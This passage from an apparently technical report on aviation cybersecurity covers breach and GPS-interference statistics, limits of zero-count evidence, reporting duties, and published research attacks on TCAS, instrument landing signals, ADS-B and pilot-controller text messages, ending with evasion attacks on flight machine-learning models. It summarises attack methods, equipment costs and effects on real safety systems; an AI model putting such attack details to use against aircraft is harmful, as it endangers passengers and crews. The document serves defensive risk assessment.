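EATM-CERT reported that none of the 2023 events affected flight safety. For 2024, Mana wrote that the team knew of no events that compromised flight safety except interference with satellite navigation. An intruder could reach an aircraft system without affecting flight safety, so the number of events that involved aircraft systems can't be determined from either statement. In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office knew of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, which is closer to such a count. The best available count is therefore zero breaches of aircraft systems outside satellite navigation.

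For 2025, the Commission lists ransomware, data breaches, compromised suppliers, politically motivated attacks and leaks. Its main example is the attack on MUSE, a Collins Aerospace system that airports use for check-in and boarding. Several major European airports had to process passengers by hand, which caused long queues, delays and cancellations. The Commission mentions no effect on aircraft in flight.

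Reported trends depend on what is counted. EATM-CERT recorded 108 ransomware attacks on aviation in 2023, and Mana gave 127 for 2024, a rise of 18%. Thales, which sells security products, reported a 600% rise in ransomware attacks in one year in its press release *Aviation sector sees 600% year-on-year increase in cyberattacks* (2025), which counted 27 major attacks between January 2024 and April 2025. Both percentages may be correct, since a small class of major attacks can multiply while the total hardly changes. Neither percentage is a reason to change the threat level for an aircraft system.

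### Interference with satellite navigation

Aircraft take their position and the exact time from satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). The signals are weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a jammer can overpower them. The receiver then cannot calculate a position, and the crew usually notices. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. The error can spread to the terrain warning system, to the position the aircraft broadcasts to air traffic control, and to other equipment that relies on GPS.

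Spoofing is a breach, but jamming is not, because it blocks a signal without getting past any protection. Jamming also falls outside the regulators' definition of an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, so the security risk assessment does not cover this part of the best-measured threat to aircraft. The manufacturer must still consider the loss of GPS in the safety assessment.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects flight recordings from more than 300 operators through its flight data exchange, and reports from airlines through its incident data exchange. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the recordings to count losses of the GPS signal. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives figures from both exchanges.

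Authorities use aircraft position broadcasts, which include a code for how reliable the position is. EASA divides the number of aircraft with a poor code by the total for that day, then averages the result over 7 and 30 days. It also looks for jumps between positions that would require a physically impossible speed, a possible sign of spoofing. Six countries around the Baltic used these broadcasts for the figures in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025).

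| Event | Period | Rate or share | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPS signal, recorded on board | 2021 | 28.1 per 1,000 | Flights in IATA's flight data exchange | IATA |
| Loss of GPS signal, recorded on board | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 | Flights in IATA's flight data exchange | IATA |
| Loss of GPS signal, recorded on board | January 2023 to September 2024 | 79.85 per 1,000 | About 12.5 million flights | Faqir |
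| Ground-proximity warning in cruise, recorded on board | January 2023 to September 2024 | 1.20 per 1,000 | About 12.5 million flights | Faqir |
| Jamming or spoofing, reported | January 2023 to September 2024 | 0.77 per 1,000 | About 47 million flights | Faqir |
| Interference visible in position broadcasts | May 2024 | 7.5% | Flights in six Baltic-area regions | ICAO |
| Interference visible in position broadcasts | April 2025 | 27.4% | Flights in six Baltic-area regions | ICAO |

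The Baltic figure for April 2025 represents 41,282 flights in one of the worst-affected parts of the world, so it is a poor guide to flights elsewhere. BTA's *Around 40% of Civil Flights in Europe Operate in Areas with Jammed* reports a higher share from the EU's defence commissioner, but this counts every flight that passes through affected zones, whether or not anything happened to it. The RNT Foundation's *Dangerous & Costly to Airlines* (2021) cites a similar EUROCONTROL measure of 38.5%. If the two measures are comparable, exposure hardly changed while the rate of recorded losses doubled.

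Faqir's figures also show about 100 recorded losses of signal for every reported case of interference, after adjusting for the number of flights. This ratio is rough because the recordings and the reports cover different flights. IATA's later document gives lower rates of recorded loss, 39.9 per 1,000 flights for 2023 and 56.1 for 2024, which would reduce the ratio to between 50 and 75. A crew that loses the signal five times on one flight may file only one report, and solar storms or reflected signals cause some of the losses. Even so, reports alone would miss most of the interference.

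The recordings show losses of signal but not spoofing, and IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026. Figures for spoofing therefore come mostly from reports. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, IATA recorded 193% more spoofing incidents and 67% more jamming incidents in 2025 than in 2023. Mana gives up to 1,500 cases of spoofing a day between early 2024 and August 2024. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites an FAA average of 900 reports a day for June 2025. Mana's figure is a peak and the FAA's is an average, so together they do not show a fall.

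The closest figure to a count of safety effects is the rate of 1.20 ground-proximity warnings per 1,000 flights in cruise. Aircraft at cruising altitude are rarely near the ground, so most of these warnings must be false. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes other effects that reach air traffic control, including uncoordinated climbs, route deviations and more requests for radar guidance. Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) points out that aircraft remain fully controllable, but the crew's workload rises and the cause may be unclear at first. The effects can also outlast the attack. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

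Military forces are currently the main source of deliberate, severe interference with satellite navigation, according to IATA. The International Telecommunication Union traced the signals in the Baltic region to Russian territory. *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (The Star, 2025) reports that ICAO's assembly condemned the interference by a large majority. EASA and EUROCONTROL assume that it will persist, and aim to contain it for at least the next three years. The number of attacks thus depends largely on wars and military decisions, which an aircraft maker cannot control or predict.

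### Breaches of machine-learning functions

None of these counts includes a breach of a machine-learning function in flight. EATM-CERT and the Commission mention AI in connection with attacks only as a tool for the attacker. Mana expects AI to make attacks cheaper, more sophisticated and available to more people.

The absence of recorded breaches is weak evidence that such functions are secure. Few of them are in service, and EASA's guidance still excludes machine learning from the most critical items. The reporting categories would also hide a breach. If a spoofed position caused a wrong output from a model that uses position as an input, the airline would probably report spoofing. If a false label in the training data caused a wrong output years later, a mechanic might record a faulty part.

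The interference figures matter for any model that takes the aircraft's position as an input, because such a model already has to work in places where somebody falsifies that input. For example, a landing system might recognise runways with a camera and check the result against GPS. Its maker cannot rely on that check near the Baltic, where a false GPS position might cause the system to reject a correct result from the camera.

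### What a count of zero can prove

Suppose that an airline fleet with a machine-learning function has flown 2 million hours without a recorded breach. Suppose also that breaches occur independently of one another at a constant average rate, λ per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). As with error-free tests of a model, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

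e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

With *T* at 2 million hours, the bound is 1.5 breaches per million flight hours. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one breach by now. The limit for catastrophic failures, used here only for comparison, is one per billion flight hours, which is 1,500 times lower. The fleet would need 3 billion hours without a breach to lower the bound to that limit, which would take 1,500 years at 2 million hours a year.

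The calculation also assumes that people notice every breach. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*dT*). It doubles to 3 per million hours if they notice half, and rises to 75 per million if they notice one in 50, which is roughly the share of recorded GPS losses that airlines report. A lost GPS signal is conspicuous, whereas an intruder usually tries to stay hidden, so *d* could be lower still, and records of noticed breaches don't show how many went unnoticed.

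Butler and Finelli identified a similar limit in 1993, without considering attackers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Running several separately written versions does not help, because showing that they fail independently would also take an unrealistic amount of testing.

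Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. If an engineer at first regards every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees *T* hours without a failure, the engineer's probability of a further *t* hours without a failure is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Two million hours without a failure would therefore justify only a 50% probability that the next two million will also be free of failures. The engineer can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief, based on other evidence, that the software is good, and most of the confidence then comes from that belief.

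Attacks make the calculation even less reliable, because attackers' behaviour violates both of its assumptions. The rate is not constant. In the six Baltic-area regions, the share of affected flights rose from 7.5% to 27.4% in eleven months, while the aircraft changed little. Even a precise bound, calculated from a large number of early flights, would soon have been badly wrong.

The formula also raises the upper bound too little after a breach. One breach in the fleet's 2 million hours would raise it only from 1.5 to about 2.4 per million hours, because the formula counts the breach as an isolated chance event rather than as proof that an attack method works.

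The events are also not independent. Suppose that the 2 million hours came from 1,000 aircraft that each flew 2,000 hours in a year, all using the same AI model. A corrupted model update could reach all of them at once, so the evidence about a fleet-wide attack is one year without an attack, rather than 1,000 separate tests. With *T* equal to one year, 3/*T* gives an upper bound of three such attacks a year, which is of no practical use to an assessor.

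A count of zero also does not distinguish good protection from a lack of attempts. Counting the attempts that a security measure stopped would give a better measure of protection. If it stopped 30 independent attempts out of 30, the 95% upper bound on an attempt's chance of success would be about 10%. This bound would hold only for attackers no more capable than those who made the 30 attempts.

### Using counts in the assessment

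Counts of attacks and breaches can still change an assessment, starting with the level of threat. Under ICAO's guidance on cyber risk, specialists first judge how likely an attack is from the attacker's intent and capability, ignoring any protection. ICAO recommends repeating the assessment when threats change. It also advises users to consider whether their field already has an established method, as aircraft certification does.

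Records of attacks are direct evidence of attackers' intent and capability. ICAO's paper on the Baltic describes a single transmitter at Rostov that spoofed 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025, causing the aircraft to broadcast positions on a circle around the city. Given this record, no maker can justify a low threat level by claiming that spoofing an airliner is too difficult. However, several years without a recorded attack do not show that an attack is infeasible, particularly for a new kind of function that few people have tried to attack.

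Counts can also test the assumptions behind a design. If a maker assumed that a loss of GPS lasts only a few minutes, IATA's finding on recovery times contradicts that assumption. If a fault tree treats the loss of two GPS receivers on one aircraft as independent failures, the interference data contradict it too, because a single jammer affects both receivers. These uses do not require a precise rate or a prediction of what attackers will do next.

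EASA's guidance on machine learning has two objectives for collecting such evidence in service. Under objective SA-02, the maker identifies which data to record for the continuous safety assessment, the part that continues after approval. The data should reveal problems and gradual declines in performance that could reduce safety margins. They should also show whether the design assumptions still hold, such as whether inputs still fall within the operational design domain. EASA expects the maker to protect the integrity of the data, which matters for security because an intruder who can edit the logs can remove the traces of an attack.

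Objective SA-03 requires the maker to decide in advance what it will do with the data and to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The data must include near misses, and the maker must be able to trace a problem to its cause and trigger corrective action. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with data from service to check whether the safety objectives are still met.

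For ADIMA, the LED-recognition system, the maker might record every measured curve, the model's answer and the monitor's decision. If the monitor normally rejects one curve in 10,000, the maker could investigate any aircraft whose rate exceeds five in 10,000 over 30 days. An increase might mean a bad batch of LEDs, sensor drift or somebody experimenting with unapproved devices.

This metric would catch clumsy attacks but miss successful evasion attacks, in which the monitor accepts the curve and the log shows a normal LED. Fewer rejections could mean that an attacker has learned to avoid them. The maker therefore needs a check that does not depend on the model, such as having mechanics compare a sample of ADIMA's answers with the devices plugged in. The maker could also search for curves that are identical to the last digit, because real measurements vary slightly and an exact repeat suggests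 a forgery.

When service data suggest a problem, the ordinary airworthiness rules apply. Under Part 21, the EU's rules for aircraft design and production, the maker collects and analyses reports from service, notifies the authority of any potentially unsafe condition and investigates it. If there is an unsafe condition, the authority issues an airworthiness directive with a corrective action and a deadline. One well-documented breach can be enough to start this process, and the Bombardier directive on network interfaces shows that authorities may act on a weakness alone.

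### Who has to report

The two Part-IS regulations extend these duties from the aircraft to organisations' own information security. According to EASA, the first became applicable on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026. The first covers design and production organisations, aerodrome operators and apron management services. The second covers airlines, maintenance organisations, air traffic control providers, the authorities themselves and others. Organisations must also report incidents and vulnerabilities that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety.

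EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2023), the draft guidance on Part-IS, bases the risk assessment on threat scenarios, as AMC 20-42 does, but also has organisations identify which other organisations they share risks with. EASA notes that an incident may affect safety immediately in one organisation and only later in another.

That delay is especially important for machine learning. A break-in at a company that labels training images would look like an ordinary office breach, and in EATM-CERT's figures it would be one of thousands. But an intruder who changed some of the labels could be starting a poisoning attack on an aircraft that does not yet exist, and one who copied the model could be preparing an evasion attack. Separating breaches that affect an aircraft function from those that affect an office network therefore works less well for these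 systems. The labelling company needs to tell the aircraft maker about the break-in, and the maker needs a record of which data came from that company.

Pilots, mechanics and controllers report safety events under the EU's general law on occurrence reporting, Regulation 376/2014, normally within 72 hours. They report what they see, such as a map that has shifted or a light that does not work, and often cannot tell whether an attacker caused it. IATA advises airlines to confirm that a loss of satellite navigation was not an equipment fault before they report interference. This is fairly easy for GPS because other aircraft nearby lose the signal too. A machine-learning model can give a wrong answer without any fault or attack, so an isolated error will seldom raise suspicion. Someone has to compare errors across the fleet to notice that they all involve the same type of input.

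EUROCAE's ED-206, which RTCA publishes as DO-392, gives guidance on managing information security events. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024), the joint standards committee planned to update the guidance to address performance requirements for event reporting. Such requirements would be valuable if they covered the share of attacks an organisation must detect. Without them, two airlines can both report every attack they find, even if one finds 90% of attacks and the other 10%.

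### Why a falling count may be bad news

The number of recorded attacks is the number that occur, multiplied by the share that people notice and the share of those that they report. Suppose people report every attack they notice. If there are 200 attacks in one year and people notice half, the count is 100. If there are 300 the next year, but they are better hidden and people notice only a quarter, the count falls to 75 even though attacks have increased by half.

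The interference data suggest several ways a recorded total could fall without a fall in actual events. Franklin writes that jamming and spoofing are no longer isolated events for many crews. Crews who meet them every week may stop reporting them. A change in who contributes can also lower a total, just as new contributors raised EATM-CERT's. EASA and EUROCONTROL plan common criteria for when an episode of interference begins and ends. Without them, one organisation may record a long disturbance as a single event and another as twenty.

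Attackers may also switch to a method that the count does not cover. A jammed receiver loses its position, but a spoofed receiver can keep calculating one, so a shift from jamming to spoofing could reduce recorded signal losses while the danger grew. IATA's rate of signal loss barely changed from 2024 to 2025, going from 56.1 to 57.1 per 1,000 flights, after rising sharply the year before. Reports of spoofing grew much faster than reports of jamming between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 rate is provisional and the levelling may have other explanations, but it does not prove that interference has stopped growing.

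An assessor who sees the number of reported incidents fall should ask for evidence of how well incidents are detected. The assessor can compare the reports with a source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, as IATA can with its recordings. EASA and EUROCONTROL want to know whether logs that airlines download after each flight could serve this purpose, and they plan to set minimum requirements for monitoring tools.

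Another check is to plant events. On a test aircraft or in a copy of the ground system, the maker could feed 40 forged curves to ADIMA without telling the people who review the logs. If they found 30, the maker could put *d* at roughly 75% for forgeries of that kind. The result would not apply to other attacks, and reviewers who knew that a test was under way would probably do better than usual. The test would still give the maker a measured value for *d*, which it would otherwise have to guess.

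## Security tests that found vulnerabilities in aircraft systems

Security testers examine real equipment, or the documents that describe it, to find weaknesses before attackers use them. The best-documented results in aviation concern the radio links that carry the positions of other aircraft, guidance to the runway and instructions from controllers. A machine-learning model may take any of these as input. It can process a false position correctly and still give a dangerous answer. Making the model harder to fool would not help, because a false position can look exactly like a true one.

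### False aircraft on the collision-avoidance display

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is the last protection against a mid-air collision, and almost every commercial aircraft has to carry it. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS gives the pilots a warning (a traffic advisory). If the danger grows, it gives a command (a resolution advisory), such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must follow the command, and some newer airliners carry it out automatically.

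TCAS does not check who sent a reply. Researchers had long suspected that an attacker could use this to make it detect an aircraft that does not exist, but their attempts failed because the false replies arrived too late for TCAS's distance measurement. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, were the first to succeed against certified equipment. They connected a Garmin TCAS unit to a simulator that supplied flight data, and kept its antennas in a metal enclosure so that no signals escaped. They assume a professional attacker with about $10,000 of commercially available equipment and a fixed location within radio range. The attacker needs no access to the aircraft, the airline or the manufacturer.

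In 200 trials with a false aircraft placed close by, traffic advisories appeared within 10 seconds and resolution advisories within 20. The method works from up to 4.2 km away. An airliner at cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which the researchers estimate gives the attacker about an 80% chance of causing a false command.

That figure is an attack success rate under laboratory assumptions. An airliner at cruising altitude is about 10 km up, beyond the range of this ground equipment, so the finding mainly concerns aircraft near airports. These fly more slowly and stay in range longer, which helps the attacker. But no other aircraft shared the frequency in the laboratory, and a real attacker would also need a powerful transmitter and precise knowledge of the target's position.

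Another of their attacks takes much less skill. Ground stations can remotely lower the sensitivity of TCAS to avoid nuisance alarms during parallel approaches, and TCAS does not check that the command is genuine. Every false command in the test switched off the resolution advisories and left only the warnings. The setting expires after four minutes unless somebody renews it.

The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted accepted the results but saw no need to act, because the flaws are in the common standard and affect every compliant unit. EASA met the researchers and agreed to consider the findings in future decisions. The FAA, Boeing and Thales had not acknowledged the report when the paper went to press, so the researchers asked CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for help. On 21 January 2025, CISA announced an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*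 (CISA, 2025). CISA concludes that a newer transponder, or the planned successor system ACAS X, fully removes the weakness in the sensitivity command, but it knows of no mitigation for false aircraft. It considers both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting".

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan airport in Washington received commands to avoid aircraft that neither they nor the controllers could see. In *Unknown Target*, a conference paper from February 2026, Longo, Ratto and colleagues analysed public flight data and found a pattern consistent with a transmitted false aircraft. They reproduced the most likely method in the laboratory and narrowed the source to an area of 4.3 km² near restricted airspace. They did not establish who ran the transmitter or why, and the cause may not have been hostile. *DC False Alerts*, which OPSGROUP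 wrote for flight operators, describes an attack as unlikely but not impossible. If the researchers are right, the number of known breaches of aircraft systems outside satellite navigation is no longer zero, and a manufacturer can't justify a low threat level by citing CISA's opinion.

### Landing signals and position broadcasts

The instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway with two radio signals, one for left and right and one for the angle of descent. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) sent false signals to aviation-grade portable receivers and could move the needle that shows deviation from the approach path to any position they chose. An attacker could do this with inexpensive radio equipment on board the aircraft or near the approach path.

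To see what this would do to a landing, they linked the equipment to X-Plane, a flight simulator, and had its autopilot land five times at each setting. A sideways error of 0.5° moved the touchdown point about 18 m from the centreline, close to the edge of the runway. An error of 1.5° moved it more than 50 m. When they lowered the descent angle from 3° to 2.9°, the simulated aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. The readings changed without a sudden jump that might have made a crew suspicious.

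Sathaye and colleagues did not test a real aircraft, whose structure and antenna positions would affect the power an attacker needs. Their tests also used an autopilot, with no pilot to check the runway by eye. In a category I landing, pilots must see the runway by a height of 60 m or break off the approach. In category III, which airlines use in fog, that height can be as low as 15 m. An aircraft flying at 260 km/h down a 3° slope descends almost 4 metres per second, so it is about 16 seconds from touchdown at 60 m and 4 seconds at 15 m. The same false signal might therefore cause an aborted landing in category I but an accident in category III.

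CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of the EU institutions, responded with a memo, *Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019). It warned that attackers could change an aircraft's course with commercially available equipment. The memo relied on public information rather than new tests. According to Sathaye and colleagues, adding cryptographic authentication to the signals would not be enough, because an attacker could record genuine signals and retransmit them.

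A landing system that recognises runways with a camera could serve as a check on these radio signals, but its usefulness depends on the alarm threshold. If the maker limits false alarms by setting the alarm to sound only when the camera and the radio signal differ by more than 1°, an attacker could introduce an error of 0.5° without triggering it. With that error, the simulated aircraft landed near the runway's edge. The maker therefore has to set the threshold according to how much displacement is safe, even if this means more false alarms.

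The position broadcasts that aircraft send through ADS-B are easier to falsify because they have no authentication. Sathaye and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inserted aircraft that did not exist or changed the apparent route of real ones. A receiver that accepts the broadcast position without checking it lacks the distance measurement that long protected TCAS. False aircraft could affect a model that predicts traffic from these broadcasts, both as inputs during operation and as recordings in its training data.

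Longo and colleagues urge authorities not to let future collision-avoidance standards rely only on what aircraft report about themselves. They also mention discussions about making room in each message for more data, possibly including authentication. However, old and new equipment would have to work together for years, and attackers can keep sending unauthenticated messages as long as receivers accept them.

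### Text messages between pilots and controllers

GAO's September 2026 report is an audit rather than a laboratory test. GAO reviewed the FAA's own vulnerability assessments, compared eight radio-dependent air traffic systems with federal security guidance, and interviewed officials and industry representatives. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), a critical commentary on the report, identifies the text-message applications as ACARS, which also carries airlines' operational messages, and CPDLC, which links pilots and controllers.

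*US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that both applications date from before modern safeguards were common and lack the usual encryption. An attacker needs a suitable radio transmitter but no password. Besides the false cancellation of a clearance, GAO describes a false message that could lead to an unsafe flight. Both scenarios are plausible, but the audit did not measure how often a crew would believe such a message.

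The FAA relied on one general assessment of radio threats for seven of the eight systems, Bureaucracy Times reports. GAO objected that this treats every system's exposure as roughly the same, regardless of its design and protections. The FAA also cannot detect all such attacks as they happen and investigates only after somebody reports one. Officials blamed the budget for the lack of detection tools, according to GAO's November 2026 blog post *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. On the FAA's behalf, the Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, including one to plan stronger authentication for the text messages.

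Two months earlier, GAO had concluded that the FAA's process for certifying aircraft follows all the key practices for reducing cyber risks to avionics. The two results are compatible because certification covers what a manufacturer puts on an aircraft, while a message format is shared with the controllers and networks at the other end, so a manufacturer cannot add authentication on its own. A machine-learning assistant that reads clearances and suggests the next radio frequency could work correctly and still pass a forged instruction to the pilot.

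### From a finding to a failure condition

Testers usually report that a component does something it should not. The effect on safety depends on the aircraft it is installed in. Security engineers therefore ask whether an attacker can reach the weakness on that aircraft, which threat scenario it makes possible, which failure condition would result and which existing measures block the attack.

The table applies these questions to an invented case and a real one. In the invented case, a scan of the seat-back screens finds 60 known flaws in their commercial software, ten of which have a severity score above 9 out of 10. The screens receive the aircraft's position for the moving map over a link whose hardware can carry data only to the screens. The real case is the TCAS flaw that allows false aircraft to appear.

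| Question | 60 flaws in the seat screens | One flaw in TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach it? | Yes, from a passenger seat | Yes, by radio, mainly near airports |
| Which threat scenario does it complete? | A passenger takes control of the screens | A false aircraft triggers a command to climb or descend |
| Which failure condition follows? | Screens go dark or show false content until the crew switches them off: no safety effect | An unnecessary manoeuvre, possibly towards other traffic: probably major or worse |
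| What already blocks or limits it? | The one-way link keeps the attacker away from the avionics | No commands below about 1,000 feet; little else is reliable |

An attacker who exploited all 60 flaws in the screens would still not reach a system that matters for safety. The engineers should therefore put most of their effort into confirming that the aircraft has the link shown in the drawings and that nothing bypasses it. A mechanic's laptop connected to both networks would create another path, and an attacker could then use the flaws in the screens as the first step in an attack on the avionics.

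The safety assessment for TCAS should already cover false commands caused by faults. A sudden manoeuvre increases the crew's workload and can injure people not wearing seat belts, which fits the description of a major failure condition. It could be worse if the manoeuvre brings the aircraft close to another. The existing protections do little to prevent such a manoeuvre. The controller may see that there is no other aircraft, but TCAS works independently of controllers so that it can catch their mistakes, and pilots are instructed to follow its commands even if they see no other aircraft themselves.

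Telling pilots to distrust the commands could make matters worse, since crews have had fatal accidents after ignoring genuine ones. Longo and colleagues prefer technical checks that each aircraft can make on its own. For example, the equipment could measure the vertical angle at which a signal arrives. If a supposed aircraft overhead is really a transmitter on the ground, the signal will come from below. Once tests show that this check works and rarely rejects a real aircraft, a manufacturer could credit it as a security measure and lower the level of threat.

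The answers also must be worked out again for each new use of the same data. If a maker feeds TCAS tracks into a model that recommends routes, the flaw creates a second threat scenario. The protection below 1,000 feet might not apply in that scenario, because the limit is part of TCAS, not the new model.

### Counts and severity scores

An assessor who only counted flaws would rank the seat screens as 60 times more dangerous than TCAS. Severity scores are an alternative, but the basic score in the usual system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), does not account for altitude, weather, other traffic or the crew's ability to cope. It runs from 0 to 10 and is based on how an attacker reaches a flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how the attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems.

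Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, CISA gives the false-aircraft flaw a score of 6.1 and the flaw that switches off resolution advisories 8.2. The false-aircraft flaw could well be the greater safety risk, because it can cause a dangerous manoeuvre where there was no danger before. Switching off the advisories causes harm only if two aircraft come onto a collision course while they are off and neither the controllers nor the pilots prevent the collision. The advisory flaw also has a complete fix, while the false-aircraft flaw has none. The advisory attack is still serious, because an attacker could use it on many aircraft at once, but its higher score is not enough to decide which flaw a maker should deal with first.

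The scores also depend on who calculates them and how. For the flaw that switches off advisories, Tenable's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, lists scores of 5, 7.5 and 7.1 under three versions of CVSS. These differ from CISA's 8.2 partly because Tenable's two older scores are based on an attack over any network, while CISA assumes that the attacker must be nearby. CISA's advisory is also inconsistent, because it describes both flaws as having high attack complexity but scores this one as having low complexity. The low rating agrees better with the researchers' own experience.

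Estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw have a different weakness. The listing *CVE-2024-11166* (2025) gives this flaw a 0.07% predicted chance of exploitation, but such predictions rely heavily on attacks detected on ordinary computer networks, which have many sensors. Hardly anyone monitors for false radio commands to a single aircraft.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which is good at finding flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

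If the share of flaws that are exploited was 1.4% in both years, the much larger total means more exploited flaws, about 1,400 in 2026 compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The 1.4% figure is an average over products of every kind, most of which attract different attackers from those who would target an airliner, so it is not the probability that someone will exploit a particular flaw in an aircraft.

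The surge affects aircraft makers through the commercial software they use. In a 2020 report, GAO listed unpatched commercial software among the possible sources of avionics vulnerabilities. If 1% of the 100,000 flaws were in components that a maker uses, and each took four hours to assess, the maker would need 4,000 hours, which is more than two people work in a year. An accurate list of its software components and the connections between them would let the maker quickly set aside flaws that attackers cannot reach. Without that list, it may spend months assessing flaws in seat screens before it gets to one in a safety function.

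### From disclosure to an approved repair

Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the manufacturers and authorities before publishing it, to give them time to respond. Longo and colleagues published their measurements but withheld the attack software. Organisations subject to Part-IS may also have to report the flaw. Aviation relies partly on outside researchers to find flaws. In a 2020 report, GAO recommended that the FAA develop procedures for safe, independent security testing of aircraft already in service. The FAA accepted the report's other five recommendations but not this one.

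While engineers work on a repair, the manufacturer and the authority have to decide whether aircraft can keep flying as before. They can impose an interim operating limit, such as a ban on using a camera-based landing function in fog, or require a physical barrier, such as the locks on the Bombardier network interfaces. An interim limit needs its own safety assessment. For example, switching off all TCAS commands would prevent false ones but would also remove the protection against real collisions. An attacker could remove the same protection with the sensitivity command.

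EUROCAE's standard ED-204A, which RTCA publishes as DO-355A, gives guidance on keeping aircraft secure in service, including how to handle software and cryptographic keys, control access to the aircraft's networks, secure maintenance laptops and other ground equipment, and manage security incidents. The manufacturer tells operators how to keep the protections effective, and operators build this into their procedures. If the assessment of ADIMA, the LED-recognition system, assumes that only laptops free of malware load its model, an airline has to keep those laptops free of malware. Otherwise the residual risk on its aircraft is higher than the authority accepted.

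Permanently repairing a flaw in an aircraft system takes longer than patching an office computer. The maker must assess how the change affects safety and security, repeat the relevant tests to the rigour of the item's development assurance level, and have the change approved under the rules for design changes. Airlines then install it on each aircraft, often during scheduled maintenance. If the flaw is in a shared standard, a maker cannot complete the repair alone. Longo and colleagues expect ACAS X to arrive in the 2030s and TCAS to remain in use for decades after that. Replacing TCAS may not remove the problem, because they also cite a simulation in which between 44% and 79% of attacks on ACAS X succeeded, with an average deviation of 590 feet.

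The obvious repair for a machine-learning function is often to add examples of the attack to the training data and retrain the model. This counts as a design change even if the code stays the same, because the model's parameters determine what the function does and are therefore part of the approved design. Retraining can change all of them, so the new model may handle the attack correctly but make new mistakes elsewhere.

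Suppose the maker of ADIMA retrains it to recognise forged curves. In the earlier example, the model passed up to 0.5% of dead LEDs as healthy, and the monitor reduced this to 0.05%. The retrained model passes only 0.4%, so tests of the model alone would show an improvement. However, its errors are of a different kind, and the old monitor rejects only 70% of them, below the required minimum of 90%. As a result, 0.12% of dead LEDs go unnoticed, more than twice as many as before. With one LED failure per 1,000 flight hours, unnoticed failures would occur about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, still below the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition.

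The maker therefore has to retest the whole AI/ML constituent, including the monitor, and review the security assessment. It must also check where the new examples came from, since an attacker who knows that the maker retrains on reported attacks could submit corrupted examples as reports.

### Cryptography that weakens during an aircraft's life

The cryptography protecting an aircraft system can become weaker without any change to the aircraft. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum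 computers, are not affected. Because they did not name the algorithms, the announcement does not establish that any aircraft system is weaker.

It does give makers a reason to review their assumptions. The assessment of ADIMA relied on a digital signature to stop an attacker from replacing the model file. If someone found a practical way to forge that kind of signature, the failure condition would stay the same, but the threat level would rise, perhaps from very low to high, on every aircraft that uses it.

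A manufacturer can prepare by recording which algorithm protects each function and designing the system so that the algorithm can be replaced. The FAA was already planning to move its air traffic systems to post-quantum cryptography, according to AeroXplorer's *Federal Watchdog Warns America's Air Traffic Control Systems Are Wide Open*. On aircraft, an update that installs a new signature check is normally signed with the old algorithm. Airlines therefore need to install it before attackers can forge the old signatures, because attackers could then send false updates too.

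## Experiments that attack machine-learning models used in flight

An evasion attack exploits a model's own errors, whereas a forged radio signal gives false information to a model that is working correctly. Researchers have tried evasion attacks on models that steer aircraft along a runway, locate the runway during landing and control small drones. Most of the experiments used stored images or a simulator, and those in real flight used small drones.

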